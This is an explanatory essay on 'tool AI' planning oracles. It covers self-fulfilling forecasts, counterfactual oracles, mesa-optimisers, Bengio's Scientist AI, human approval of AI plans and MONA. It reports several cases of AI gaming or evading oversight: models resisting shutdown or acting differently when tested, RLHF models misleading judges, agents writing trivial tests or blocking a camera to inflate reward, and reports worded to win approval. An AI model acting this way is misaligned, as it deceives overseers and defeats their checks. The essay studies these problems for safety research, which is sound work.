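A planner can score a plan only after forecasting what the plan would lead to. Karnofsky and Tallinn had agreed to treat the machine as a full AGI, and in their published emails Tallinn wrote that this made the forecasting function, `predict`, effectively "a rug" with all the potential problems underneath it. Karnofsky replied that `predict` was plain calculation, like the complex formulas that computers evaluate all the time, and that he couldn't see how it would interfere with the world.

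### Side effects of computing

In May 2011 Tallinn proposed a test for designers of seemingly safe oracles. Somebody asks the machine a very hard question, such as whether a given program will ever halt, or whether P equals NP (roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check). The designer must then explain what guarantees that the computation has no harmful side effects. Tallinn assumed that the machine would prefer a future in which it had found the answer, that it would have powerful subsystems working towards that future, and that it might know the laws of physics better than its makers.

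Karnofsky replied in one line the next day that this sounded reasonable for someone worried that their Oracle was unsafe. In June he gave a fuller answer, arguing that to compare several actions, a computer must be able to estimate the consequences of each without performing it. He argued that the human method of prediction works this way and is safe in this sense.

In Tallinn's test, the program as Karnofsky wrote it would run until its time or memory ran out, and then fail to answer. It is not written to seek a future in which the question has an answer, and it has no means of acquiring another computer. Tallinn also argued that nearly every AI system, whatever its overall purpose, contains subroutines explicitly designed to maximise something. He thought it easier to write an algorithm that maximises a quantity than one that stops once it has enough. Karnofsky said that people close to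 the Institute had often told him this, but that it had never made sense to him except for a program designed to rewrite itself or collect its own data.

The comparison with human prediction is less reassuring than Karnofsky made it sound. People can imagine the results of an action without taking it, but when a forecast is hard, they also run experiments, buy computers and ask anyone who might know. A machine that did none of this would be safer, but on some questions it would forecast worse than a person who did.

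Karnofsky's rule was that people should do nearly all the data gathering. In the part of his critique reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he adds that developers could relax this rule one domain at a time, letting the machine skip a particular step of human review once that step had clearly worked as intended. This is sensible, but a planning Oracle in regular use would slowly collect more of its data by itself.

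He also didn't expect perfect forecasts. People are much more intelligent than insects but still can't predict very precisely what a given insect will do, so he thought it might be impossible to predict people very precisely either. This is a large concession, because most important plans depend on what people decide.

### What the forecast supposes

A comment under the same post describes a problem that a tool shares with an agent. `predict(a, D)` should forecast what happens if action *a* occurs, but the "if" can mean different things. The program might assume that people carry out the plan, or that its own computation outputs the plan. It might also treat the fact that people eventually act as evidence about the state of the world.

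A program might evaluate the plan "evacuate the town" for a town below an old dam. If it assumes that the town evacuates and the rest of the world stays as it was, it predicts a few days of lost work and no drownings. If it assumes instead that it prints the word "evacuate", it has to predict how the mayor will interpret the message, whether the news will leak, and how many people will crash their cars while leaving.

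The third reading is a mistake for this purpose. Suppose that 60% of the towns in the data that evacuated were then flooded, compared with 1% of the towns that stayed put. A program that treats evacuation as evidence will forecast a 60% chance of a flood if the town leaves and 1% if it stays, and will advise everybody to stay. But towns evacuate because dams are failing, so evacuation is a sign of danger rather than a cause of it. Statisticians avoid this mistake by distinguishing between the effects of *making* something happen, which they write as do(evacuate) in this case, and what can be inferred from *learning* that it happened.

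The other two readings are both legitimate, and the choice between them affects safety. If the program forecasts what happens once people carry out the plan, wording that frightens or flatters the reader can't raise the plan's score, because the forecast begins after the reader has acted. If it forecasts what happens once it prints the plan, the score covers everything that follows from printing, including the text's effect on whoever reads it. The search will then select the printout with the best effects. Karnofsky wanted to avoid a program that chooses its output this way, and this one does so even though its last line is still `report(best)`.

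A developer could easily switch from the safer reading to the other one by accident while fixing a real fault. A road may take 24 minutes for one driver but 50 if the program recommends it to ten thousand. A forecast that assumes only that this traveller takes the road will miss the traffic jam. The obvious fix is to forecast the effect of the recommendation, which is the less safe reading.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

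Developers who train a forecaster usually grade it with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula such as squared error that gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its actual estimate. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, an assumption John McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

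Suppose that a newspaper publishes a program's estimate of the chance that a certain bank will fail. If the published risk is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. If it is 0.5 or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99. A report of 0.05 is then exactly right, and so is a report of 0.99. When a report $p$ is accurate, its expected squared error is

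$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This comes to 0.0475 for the calm report and 0.0099 for the alarming one. A program that optimizes only for accuracy, and takes the effect of its report into account, will publish 0.99 and ruin the bank, because a near-certain disaster is easier to forecast than a small risk. It will do this even though its forecast is honest and it has no goal of harming the bank.

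In this example the program at least tells the truth. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this is usually too much to hope for. They use a bank whose chance of a run rises smoothly with the reported risk:

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The accurate reports, where $f(p) = p$, are 10%, 60% and 90%. A program that minimises its expected squared error instead reports 100%, which makes the true chance of a run 94.6%. Its expected error is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an accurate report of 10% or 90%. Overstating the chance makes the run more likely and therefore easier to predict.

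Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one report is accurate and some other report scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never accurate. In their simulations with a quadratic rule, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

Better scoring rules help somewhat. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model that includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues found that for yes-or-no questions, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to an accurate one if the forecaster's influence is limited. This is impossible with more than two possible outcomes, and a planner's forecasts cover far more than two. Accuracy also doesn't settle the choice between 0.05 and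 0.99 for the bank, since both are accurate.

Another remedy is to make forecasts conditional. A program might give one probability that the bank fails if depositors withdraw their money and another if they don't, without predicting which they will do. Karnofsky's predictor already works much like this, because it forecasts what happens if people follow a plan. This is an advantage over unconditional forecasting, although publishing the forecast can still change how people carry out the plan.

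All these calculations assume a program that compares possible reports with their effects included, but a trained predictor may not do this. In the 2012 discussion on Less Wrong, one commenter argued that engineers would have to build this behaviour in deliberately. Another replied that a general predictor would have plenty of data about its own outputs and would treat them like any other fact about the world. Oesterheld and colleagues give the first commenter some support. Several ordinary learning methods, such as repeatedly refitting a model to the latest data, lead to accurate or nearly accurate reports, because the model is fitted to what happened and is not rewarded for causing it.

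But refitting can still end in the panic. If the newspaper's first report is 0.4, the bank proves fairly safe, the next report is 0.05, and later reports stay there. If the first report is 0.6, the reports settle at 0.99. In this case the outcome depends on the first report, not on any preference in the predictor.

### The counterfactual Oracle

A commenter in the same 2012 discussion suggested avoiding this problem by having the machine forecast the future as if it had just printed a blank page. The machine could also make a second forecast that included its own influence. If the two differed by more than some threshold, it could warn that the reader's reaction might make the prediction wrong.

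Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned a similar idea into a training rule. They assumed the worst about the machine: that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it maximises its reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. (Karnofsky's design was not supposed to have a reward to maximise at all, so their rule covers a more dangerous machine than his.)

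They call their design a *counterfactual Oracle*. When somebody asks it a question, it writes down an answer, and a random event then decides what happens to the answer. Usually the machine shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. Occasionally there is an "erasure". In that case nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the machine for its accuracy. The reward is

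$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o)$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the quantity in question, $S$ is a proper scoring rule, and $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. The machine can earn something only when nobody sees its answer, so it does best by reporting $E(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ given an erasure. An unread answer can't affect $F$, which makes this a single definite number.

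In the bank example, suppose that one answer in a hundred is erased and that depositors stay calm when the newspaper prints nothing. The bank then fails with probability 0.05 when the answer is erased, which is the only time the score counts. Reporting 0.99 would give an expected squared error of about 0.93 in those cases and would not raise the reward in the others, so the machine reports 0.05. An answer that tricked readers into releasing the machine would not raise its reward either, because they would see the answer only when the reward was already fixed at zero.

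Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the rule on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw a forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When the forecast was public, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and the network forecast 6, it earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error on the forecasts nobody saw fell to zero during training, but its error on the public ones did not.

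Without this rule, a forecaster graded on its public answers could report 10.5 for this company. The profit would then be 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, so the forecaster would look perfect even though its own announcement had inflated the result. The counterfactual Oracle reports 6, the profit the company would make if nobody read the forecast, so its answer will be wrong if people do read it.

This error is one drawback of the design. The machine forecasts a world without its advice, and the more people rely on the advice, the less that world resembles theirs. Training is also slow, since the machine learns only from erasures. The automatic grader must measure the result without help, and the machine must not be able to tamper with it. The design also requires that people not respond to an erasure by asking another Oracle the same question. Otherwise the first machine might predict that they will read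 the second machine's answer, and would forecast a world shaped by that answer.

Forecasts are harder to grade when they are used for planning. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. A planner may need forecasts for a million treatments, but people can test only a few of them. The method is much better suited to predicting events that will happen anyway than to predicting the effects of new actions.

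Their other design, the *low-bandwidth Oracle*, chooses from a short list of answers that people already believe to be safe, so it can't compose a persuasive message. People read its answers before it receives its reward, so it can still make an unlikely prediction come true by announcing it. If five bits is the longest message that people trust, the machine can choose among only 32 answers. Getting ten bits by asking two machines for five each is risky, because two answers that are harmless separately might be harmful together. A plan for curing a disease won't fit in five bits, but five bits might be enough to choose among 32 plans that people have written.

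### How a predictor might acquire aims

Karnofsky imagined that programmers would write the prediction formula. Today's developers instead train a network by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, without choosing how it produces those outputs. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, that training might therefore produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, which they called a mesa-optimiser. Its goal would have led to good scores during training but might not be the one the developers intended. In the worst case, a network that understood its situation would predict well during training to avoid being changed, then act on its own goal later.

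A network may have to work out good moves to predict what a chess player will do, so a strong predictor plausibly contains some planning ability. Using that ability to choose its own outputs is a further step, which Ngo and Yudkowsky later argued over. The 2019 argument shows how training might lead a network to take that step, but not that it will.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) argues that a predictor without aims could still be dangerous. Suppose a user asks for the likely text of a research paper from twenty years in the future. The prediction depends on who will be writing research papers by then. If the most likely author is a hostile AI, an accurate prediction is whatever that AI would write, and the user receives a harmful plan. The paper recommends wording requests so that a human author is the most likely one.

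Evidence from language models is now plentiful but hard to interpret. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which models deceived people, resisted being shut down while a task was unfinished, or behaved differently when they recognised a test. They suspect that a model may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, by learning to imitate human writing, and that rewarding answers for pleasing an evaluator in later training selects for outputs that steer people.

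Developers of commercial language models generally use both kinds of training, so misbehaviour in a finished model can't show whether learning to predict alone could produce it.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI* in 2025 as a system that predicts without pursuing goals. LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that Bengio founded that year, is developing the idea. The July 2026 paper gives a formal version centred on a "disinterested" Predictor, meaning one that has no preferences about the effects of its answers.

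The process starts with what the paper calls contextualisation. Ordinary text mixes facts, errors, lies and wishes, so software rewrites every source as statements that are either true or false. For example, a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a record that the Society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. The Predictor has to explain why people said what they did, unlike a language model trained on raw text, which learns to predict what they would say next.

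The Predictor takes a context $x$ and a statement $y$ and returns $Q(y \mid x)$, its probability that $y$ is true given $x$. Its developers train a neural network to approximate the answer that Bayes' rule would give, because no computer can calculate that answer exactly. The exact calculation would start with every possible causal explanation of the world, give the shorter ones more weight, and then reweight them all by how well they account for the data. The Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder for the Predictor to pursue a scheme across many questions.

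A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on a question, like the steps in a proof sketch. The Predictor rates how likely each statement is to be true and combines the ratings into an answer. Whenever the data contain somebody's claim that X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible reasons for the claim. This gives the Predictor practice at judging facts, even on subjects where its data consist almost entirely of what people say.

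The last component is the Scaffold, ordinary code that people can read. It decides whether to release an answer, using the Predictor as a Guardrail to estimate the chance of a harm the designers have specified. It compares the log-odds of the harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, with and without the release. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.70. If the limit on this rise is 0.5, the Scaffold withholds the answer, but it would allow an increase from 1% to 1.2%, which adds only about 0.18.

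Bengio and colleagues' main requirement for training is that nothing in it may reward or select a Predictor for what its answers cause. The network learns from a fixed set of records. Developers may not choose between two versions by seeing which forecasts turned out better after release. They may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as further records to explain. The Predictor still learns to forecast the consequences of actions, including those of its own reports.

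This resembles Karnofsky's fixed data set D. Karnofsky kept `execute` out of the code, and Bengio and colleagues make an important addition by also trying to keep the results of deployment out of the process that produces the code. Their Predictor learns to treat a published answer as set from outside, in the do( ) sense, so that the answer can affect its beliefs about the future but not about the past. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this precaution matters only if the predictor models the process that generates its own reports. If it is just given hypothetical reports, learning of a report and setting it are equivalent.

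For the bank, the Predictor can predict what would happen after a report of 0.05 and after a report of 0.99. The Scaffold, not the Predictor, chooses between them by written rules that people can audit, and the rules may favour the report that leads to less harm. This seems the right answer to the bank problem, but it doesn't remove goals from the system, because publishing 0.05 to save the bank is an action taken for its effect. The design puts that choice in a few lines of readable code instead of somewhere in a network.

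### The safety argument for Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues don't claim that training can never produce a dangerous Predictor. They give an upper limit on the probability:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}$$

Randomly initialised Predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in each group, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the probability that the trained Predictor is dangerous is no more than one in a million.

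The paper argues that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because a Predictor could cause a large and difficult harm only by giving the Guardrail many false reassurances that all serve the same end. Its example is a Guardrail that monitors a mental-health chatbot, and a harm that requires 100 wrong judgements for each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. Training never rewards a Predictor for its effects, so nothing should push it towards this rare pattern of errors, and the paper argues that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should therefore be small as well.

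Errors in a trained network are seldom independent, though. A Predictor that generally underestimates the harm done by flattery would misjudge most of those 10,000 replies for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues say the figure is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also accept that dangerous Predictors would be less rare if the training objective barely penalised the relevant errors. But without independence, there is little basis for estimating how small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is. The limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$ is also an assumption, and the theorem follows from it in a few lines of algebra.

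Nobody can compute either number directly. The paper suggests training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The same reasoning is meant to cover a mesa-optimiser hidden in the network. It would have to show up in the Explainer's statements or else make the coordinated errors that are rare according to the argument. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might encode beliefs that it can't express in words, so they consider the problem of uncovering its beliefs only partly solved.

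*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticises the use of the Predictor to guard a separate AI agent. It argues that such a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful system, and that if Scientist AI is as capable as the agent it guards, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. *AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable. It proposes that the Predictor estimate benefits, harms and uncertainty before an agent takes a consequential step, such as installing a software patch, with partly independent checks in case the Predictor is wrong.

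As of July 2026, the formal case was much more developed than the engineering. Bengio and colleagues list what contextualisation must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it, and they present no results from a trained Predictor. They don't plan to build one from an existing language model, though they say experiments with a retrained language model could provide evidence about the approach.

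The safety theorem deliberately leaves aside unintentional forecasting errors, which create a further difficulty for a planning Oracle. The Predictor doesn't find plans, so a planning Oracle would still need a search step. Suppose a thousand plans would each save 100 lives, and the forecasts contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. Each forecast is unbiased, but the forecast for the top-ranked plan will typically be about 132 lives, because the search selects the plan with the largest overestimate.

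Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough training, the Predictor will rarely be confident when the ideal Bayesian answer is not. "Rarely" refers to the questions the system usually receives. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, it may still be badly overconfident on some unusual questions. Searching through millions of strange plans means querying the Predictor on many such questions and keeping the plan with the best answer.

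## Explaining the plan and asking for approval

The last line of Karnofsky's program, `report(best)`, shows the user the winning plan and its forecast results. Users can refuse a bad plan only if they can see that it is bad, so much of the design's safety depends on this step. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky imagined quite different programs for it.

Karnofsky wanted a fixed display routine that puts every plan into readable form by the same rules, much as Google Maps draws every route as a line on a map. The drawing code makes no predictions about the driver, so it can't choose a picture for its effect on them. Karnofsky therefore expected no deliberate trickery from such a routine.

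In Yudkowsky's version, the program models the reader, predicts what they would believe after each possible explanation, and uses those predictions to choose one. In the comments under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he accepted that a superhuman planner might be able to explain its plans with a fixed routine, but he expected this to be at least hard. He suspected that even people can't explain things that way. A speaker may be choosing words by how the listener will understand them, even though talking doesn't feel like pursuing a goal.

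### What a fixed display leaves out

Yudkowsky's first example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If it recommended a pawn move and the user asked why, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a position that the machine had scored by formula. A fixed routine could print the tree, but nobody could read it. The routine could instead print only the line of play with the best moves found for both sides, as chess programs do. A strong player would learn a lot from that line, but it wouldn't show why the other moves lose.

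Next he imagined a planner that recommends a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The user can read every letter of the sequence but cannot work out whether the protein will fold into the promised shape.

The third example is the most troubling, because the report in it is readable. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If the routine prints only where each person ends up, the two reports are identical. Similarly, a plan to free up a lot of computer storage might overwrite everybody's music. The user would learn this only if the designers had thought to count lost music as an effect.

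The designers could have the routine list every changed file, but then it would presumably list the program's own working files too. Any action has an enormous number of consequences. If a plan changes a million things and the reader spends one second on each, reading the report takes more than 11 days without a break. A usable report has to leave out nearly everything, and deciding what to keep requires knowing what the reader cares about. The goal step had the same problem, and even a perfect forecast doesn't solve it.

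One commenter thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated how opaque AIXI would be, because its developers could print a sample of the futures it expects. If they had fed it all of Wikipedia, it could show them what Wikipedia would probably look like after the plan was carried out. This is a clever fixed display because it lets the encyclopedia's future editors choose what matters. It might well reveal a war or a famine, but it wouldn't show that one woman's records had been lost.

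Another commenter pointed out that people had already done much of the work for Google Maps, since programmers realised that a line on a map helps a driver and wrote code to draw one. A planner that covers every subject would have to discover for itself what kind of display helps with each. It would need a definition of a helpful display, and a careless one could reward displays that trick users into accepting a plan.

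### Google Maps and the Netflix Prize

Karnofsky agreed that these problems weren't trivial, but he thought ordinary software developers solved them all the time. He couldn't have understood a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the map showed him what it recommended and much of the reason. Developers usually build a program, examine what it does through an interface, and improve it without first proving that it is safe, and he asked why AGI should be different.

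Yudkowsky answered with the example of the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition to predict how customers would rate films. He described the winning entry as a blend of 107 algorithms. If a customer asked why it predicted they would enjoy a film, the only explanation would be 107 sets of calculations and how they were combined. He said most AI methods were like this. In his own plans for a Friendly AI, he expected that keeping parts of the system understandable to its programmers might account for 30% of the total difficulty, and that the project might fail at this point.

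Karnofsky replied that the people behind the winning entry probably had good interfaces for understanding its recommendations and used them to improve it. He called this an intuition and said he might look into it. Neither man offered evidence about what the team had done.

The example is weaker than it looks, because the contestants didn't need explanations to know whether their programs worked. Netflix kept some real ratings secret and measured each entry's errors against them. People can reasonably rely on a program they don't understand if they can easily compare thousands of its answers with the truth. A planner's proposal for curing a disease or writing a new constitution can't be checked this way, so its users depend on the explanation much more than Netflix did. The explanation is also much harder to produce.

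### Choosing an explanation for its effect

Suppose that the designers give up on a fixed display and let the program choose its explanation. The report step then contains a search of its own:

$$e^* = \arg\max_{e \in E} S(e)$$

$E$ is the set of explanations the program could print, and $S$ scores each one by its predicted effect on the reader. Yudkowsky considered three candidates for $S$ and thought each would go wrong.

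Rewarding explanations that leave the reader with accurate beliefs is the most natural choice, but it can still lead to harm. Viliam_Bur, a commenter on Less Wrong, imagined a patient who asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there is none, that the patient will soon die, and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. The patient believes it and, in despair, ends their own life. The forecast was accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost.

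This is a self-fulfilling forecast, like the bank run. The program could avoid it by first forecasting what happens if somebody carries out the plan, and then looking for an explanation that brings the reader's beliefs close to that forecast.

But the designers would still have to specify which of the reader's beliefs count toward the score. If a plan has a hundred effects and the reader is right about 99 of them, the explanation scores very well, even if the hundredth is the loss of the music collection. The program would also choose whatever wording gets the reader to believe its forecast, so the reader would believe a wrong forecast just as firmly.

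Another possible rule scores an explanation by how good the eventual outcome is. The program may then say something false because believing it leads the reader to do the right thing. Suppose an operation would almost certainly save a patient but carries a 2% risk of death, and the patient would refuse it on hearing the figure. The best-scoring explanation leaves the figure out. The program judges outcomes with the same utility function that picked the plan, so if a flaw in that function puts a harmful plan at the top, the rule will also favour the wording most likely to get that plan approved, and the reader's approval will provide no independent check.

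The last candidate is the reader's happiness. Yudkowsky expected a program with this rule to persuade people to take drugs. A milder result is flattery. Of the three rules, this one is closest to what developers of language models do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The raters are supposed to reward good answers, but they have to rely on what seems good to them.

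In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. After training, the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The judges accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had asked them to mislead anyone, the models had learned to invent or select supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read. The models are now old and the judges were in a hurry, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that training on people's approval made that approval a less reliable sign of a correct answer.

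### What a person's approval achieves

In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a lot about what exactly people gain by approving an AI's suggestions, but hadn't got far in stating it precisely. He meant this as a reason to employ specialists. It also leaves a gap in his case against Karnofsky, since he couldn't say the gain was small.

A Less Wrong post, *Tools versus agents*, gives an example where asking for approval helps a great deal. Somebody asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it comes up with two plans: kill everybody, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Any sane reader refuses the first plan. The person who stated the goal forgot to say that people should survive, but the reader applies that condition without having to write it down in advance. This works because the harm is obvious from a one-line description.

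In less obvious cases, approval works as a filter that lets some harmful plans through. Let $b$ be the share of harmful plans among those the planner prints, $m$ the chance that the reader approves a harmful one, and $g$ the chance that the reader approves a good one. The share of harmful plans among those approved is

$$\Pr(\text{harmful} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{b\,m}{b\,m + (1-b)\,g}$$

Suppose a careful reader approves 10% of the harmful plans and 90% of the good ones. If 10% of the printed plans are harmful, about 1.2% of the approved plans will be. If 99% are harmful, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected for very hard goals, about 92% of the approved plans will still be harmful.

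This reader would refuse about 89% of the plans in the second case, compared with 18% in the first. Someone who keeps refusing plans has reason to distrust the planner and can stop using it. However, the reader loses this warning if the planner words its reports to win approval. With $m$ at 0.9, the reader approves harmful plans at the same rate as good ones, so the filter doesn't reduce the share of harmful plans among those approved.

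Approval can also work in stages. With Karnofsky's display, a user could approve the first month of a plan and compare the result with the forecast before approving the second. This catches plans that go wrong early and gradually. It doesn't help with a plan that goes as forecast until the step that can't be undone. (It also assumes that the user keeps checking, and people who find the machine reliable may stop.)

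### Whether checking is easier than inventing

A person can approve plans they could never have thought of, as long as checking a plan is easier than inventing it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the example of academic papers, which took him months or years to write but only a couple of hours to judge. *Note on something from the superalignment section* disagrees, pointing out that unreliable findings in psychology misled whole areas of research for years. Aschenbrenner also thought the checker's advantage was limited, and that GPT-3 couldn't reliably have caught a misbehaving GPT-4.

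Inventing is in one respect easier than reviewing. A programmer can stick to methods they understand, but a reviewer has to deal with whatever the programmer wrote.

Yudkowsky made the strongest opposing claim in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 MIRI essay. He considered plans for a "pivotal act", his term for something drastic enough to stop anybody else from destroying the world with AI. If people can't already carry out such an act, he argued, the AI must know something about the world that they don't, at least that the planned actions lead to the result they want. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do. They could do so only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that field. He concluded that people can't make any such plan safe to use by checking it first.

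He compared the problem to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on laws of physics they don't know.

But the same person could find out that the air is cold by switching the machine on. Yudkowsky is probably right that people couldn't foresee every effect of a plan much cleverer than their own, but they might still have good ways to check it. The available methods depend a great deal on the subject.

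A mathematical proof is the best case for checking. An AI may have needed an extraordinary search to find it, but if the proof is in a formal language, a short program can check that each step follows from earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof sounds or why the AI wrote it. People still have to make sure that the theorem means what they think it means. For example, a proof that software never sends data to an unauthorised address is little use if the list of unauthorised addresses is incomplete.

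A drug candidate is harder to check. Nobody can read a protein sequence and see that it cures cancer, but a laboratory can make the protein, measure its shape and test it on cells and animals before giving it to volunteers. These tests provide good evidence even if nobody learns why the drug works, but they are slow and miss rare harms. If 3,000 volunteers take a drug and none has a certain serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Trials also can't reveal harms that appear only after they end. A hostile and very capable designer might make a drug that passes every trial and does damage ten years later, which an ordinary chemist has no reason to do.

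Checking is least reliable when the plan is a political strategy. Suppose a planner outputs a strategy for getting rival governments to agree to limit AI development. An expert can check the facts it cites and notice if a step is illegal or wildly implausible. But no one can run a small trial of a treaty negotiation, and the result depends on how a few hundred people react to events that will happen only once. The expert therefore has to judge the forecast largely by how convincing the explanation is, which a bad planner could manipulate. If the strategy fails, it may be unclear whether the plan was bad or unlucky.

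Most of the decisive plans Yudkowsky had in mind seem closer to the strategy than to the proof, so his claim about them is plausible. Christiano disagreed that anybody needs such a plan. He thought AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing safety research and demonstrating convincingly what unsafe systems do. He considered Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't check these contributions "clearly overconfident". How well people could check them depends largely on how closely safety research resembles mathematics. Researchers can check a machine's proposals fairly well when they have exact definitions or repeatable experiments, but a bad proposal could survive a long time if they are still arguing about what they want to define.

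### Rewarding approval instead of results

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found a reason to train a planner on a person's forecast of a plan rather than on what really happens, even though such forecasts are so fallible. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", a training method developed at Google DeepMind for systems that act in several steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that come after it. MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's opinion of where it will lead. For step $i$, the two methods maximise

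$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer must give this approval without seeing what the action led to.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem. It then wrote a program, and its score depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. For a program that detects prime numbers, the right answer to all ten tests might be "no", so a program that always prints "no" would pass. The scores went up, but the programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model got lower scores on its own tests and did better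 on the separate set. Both methods used the same rewards for each step. The only difference was that under MONA, the model gained nothing when writing the tests from making the programming step easier.

In another experiment, a program had to push a box into a hole on a simple grid. A camera watched the hole and ended the task when a box went in. The program could earn twice the reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. A program trained to look far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA version didn't.

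The method works only if the overseer's approval does not depend on the results. When Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the cheating returned. This complicates Karnofsky's hope of improving a planner by experiment. People can still learn from the results, but training the machine on them may teach it to produce results that only look good.

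A drawback of MONA is that it tends to limit a planner to plans whose merits people can see. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A system that learns from human approval would have had great difficulty discovering that move, because no human would have approved of it beforehand.

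MONA removes the incentive to cheat over several steps but not within a single step, and this limit matters more for a planning Oracle. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA the system has no incentive to control future states and rewards, but they note that it may still have one to manipulate the person giving approval, and that the method can't stop a model from telling users what they want to hear. MONA offers no protection against one persuasive report, because a planning Oracle's report is a single step with an immediate effect on the reader, though it could discourage a planner from using today's report to make tomorrow's easier to approve.

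### How persuasive a report could be

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

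The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved them by another 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, but this didn't make them significantly more persuasive. In the last experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by nearly 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

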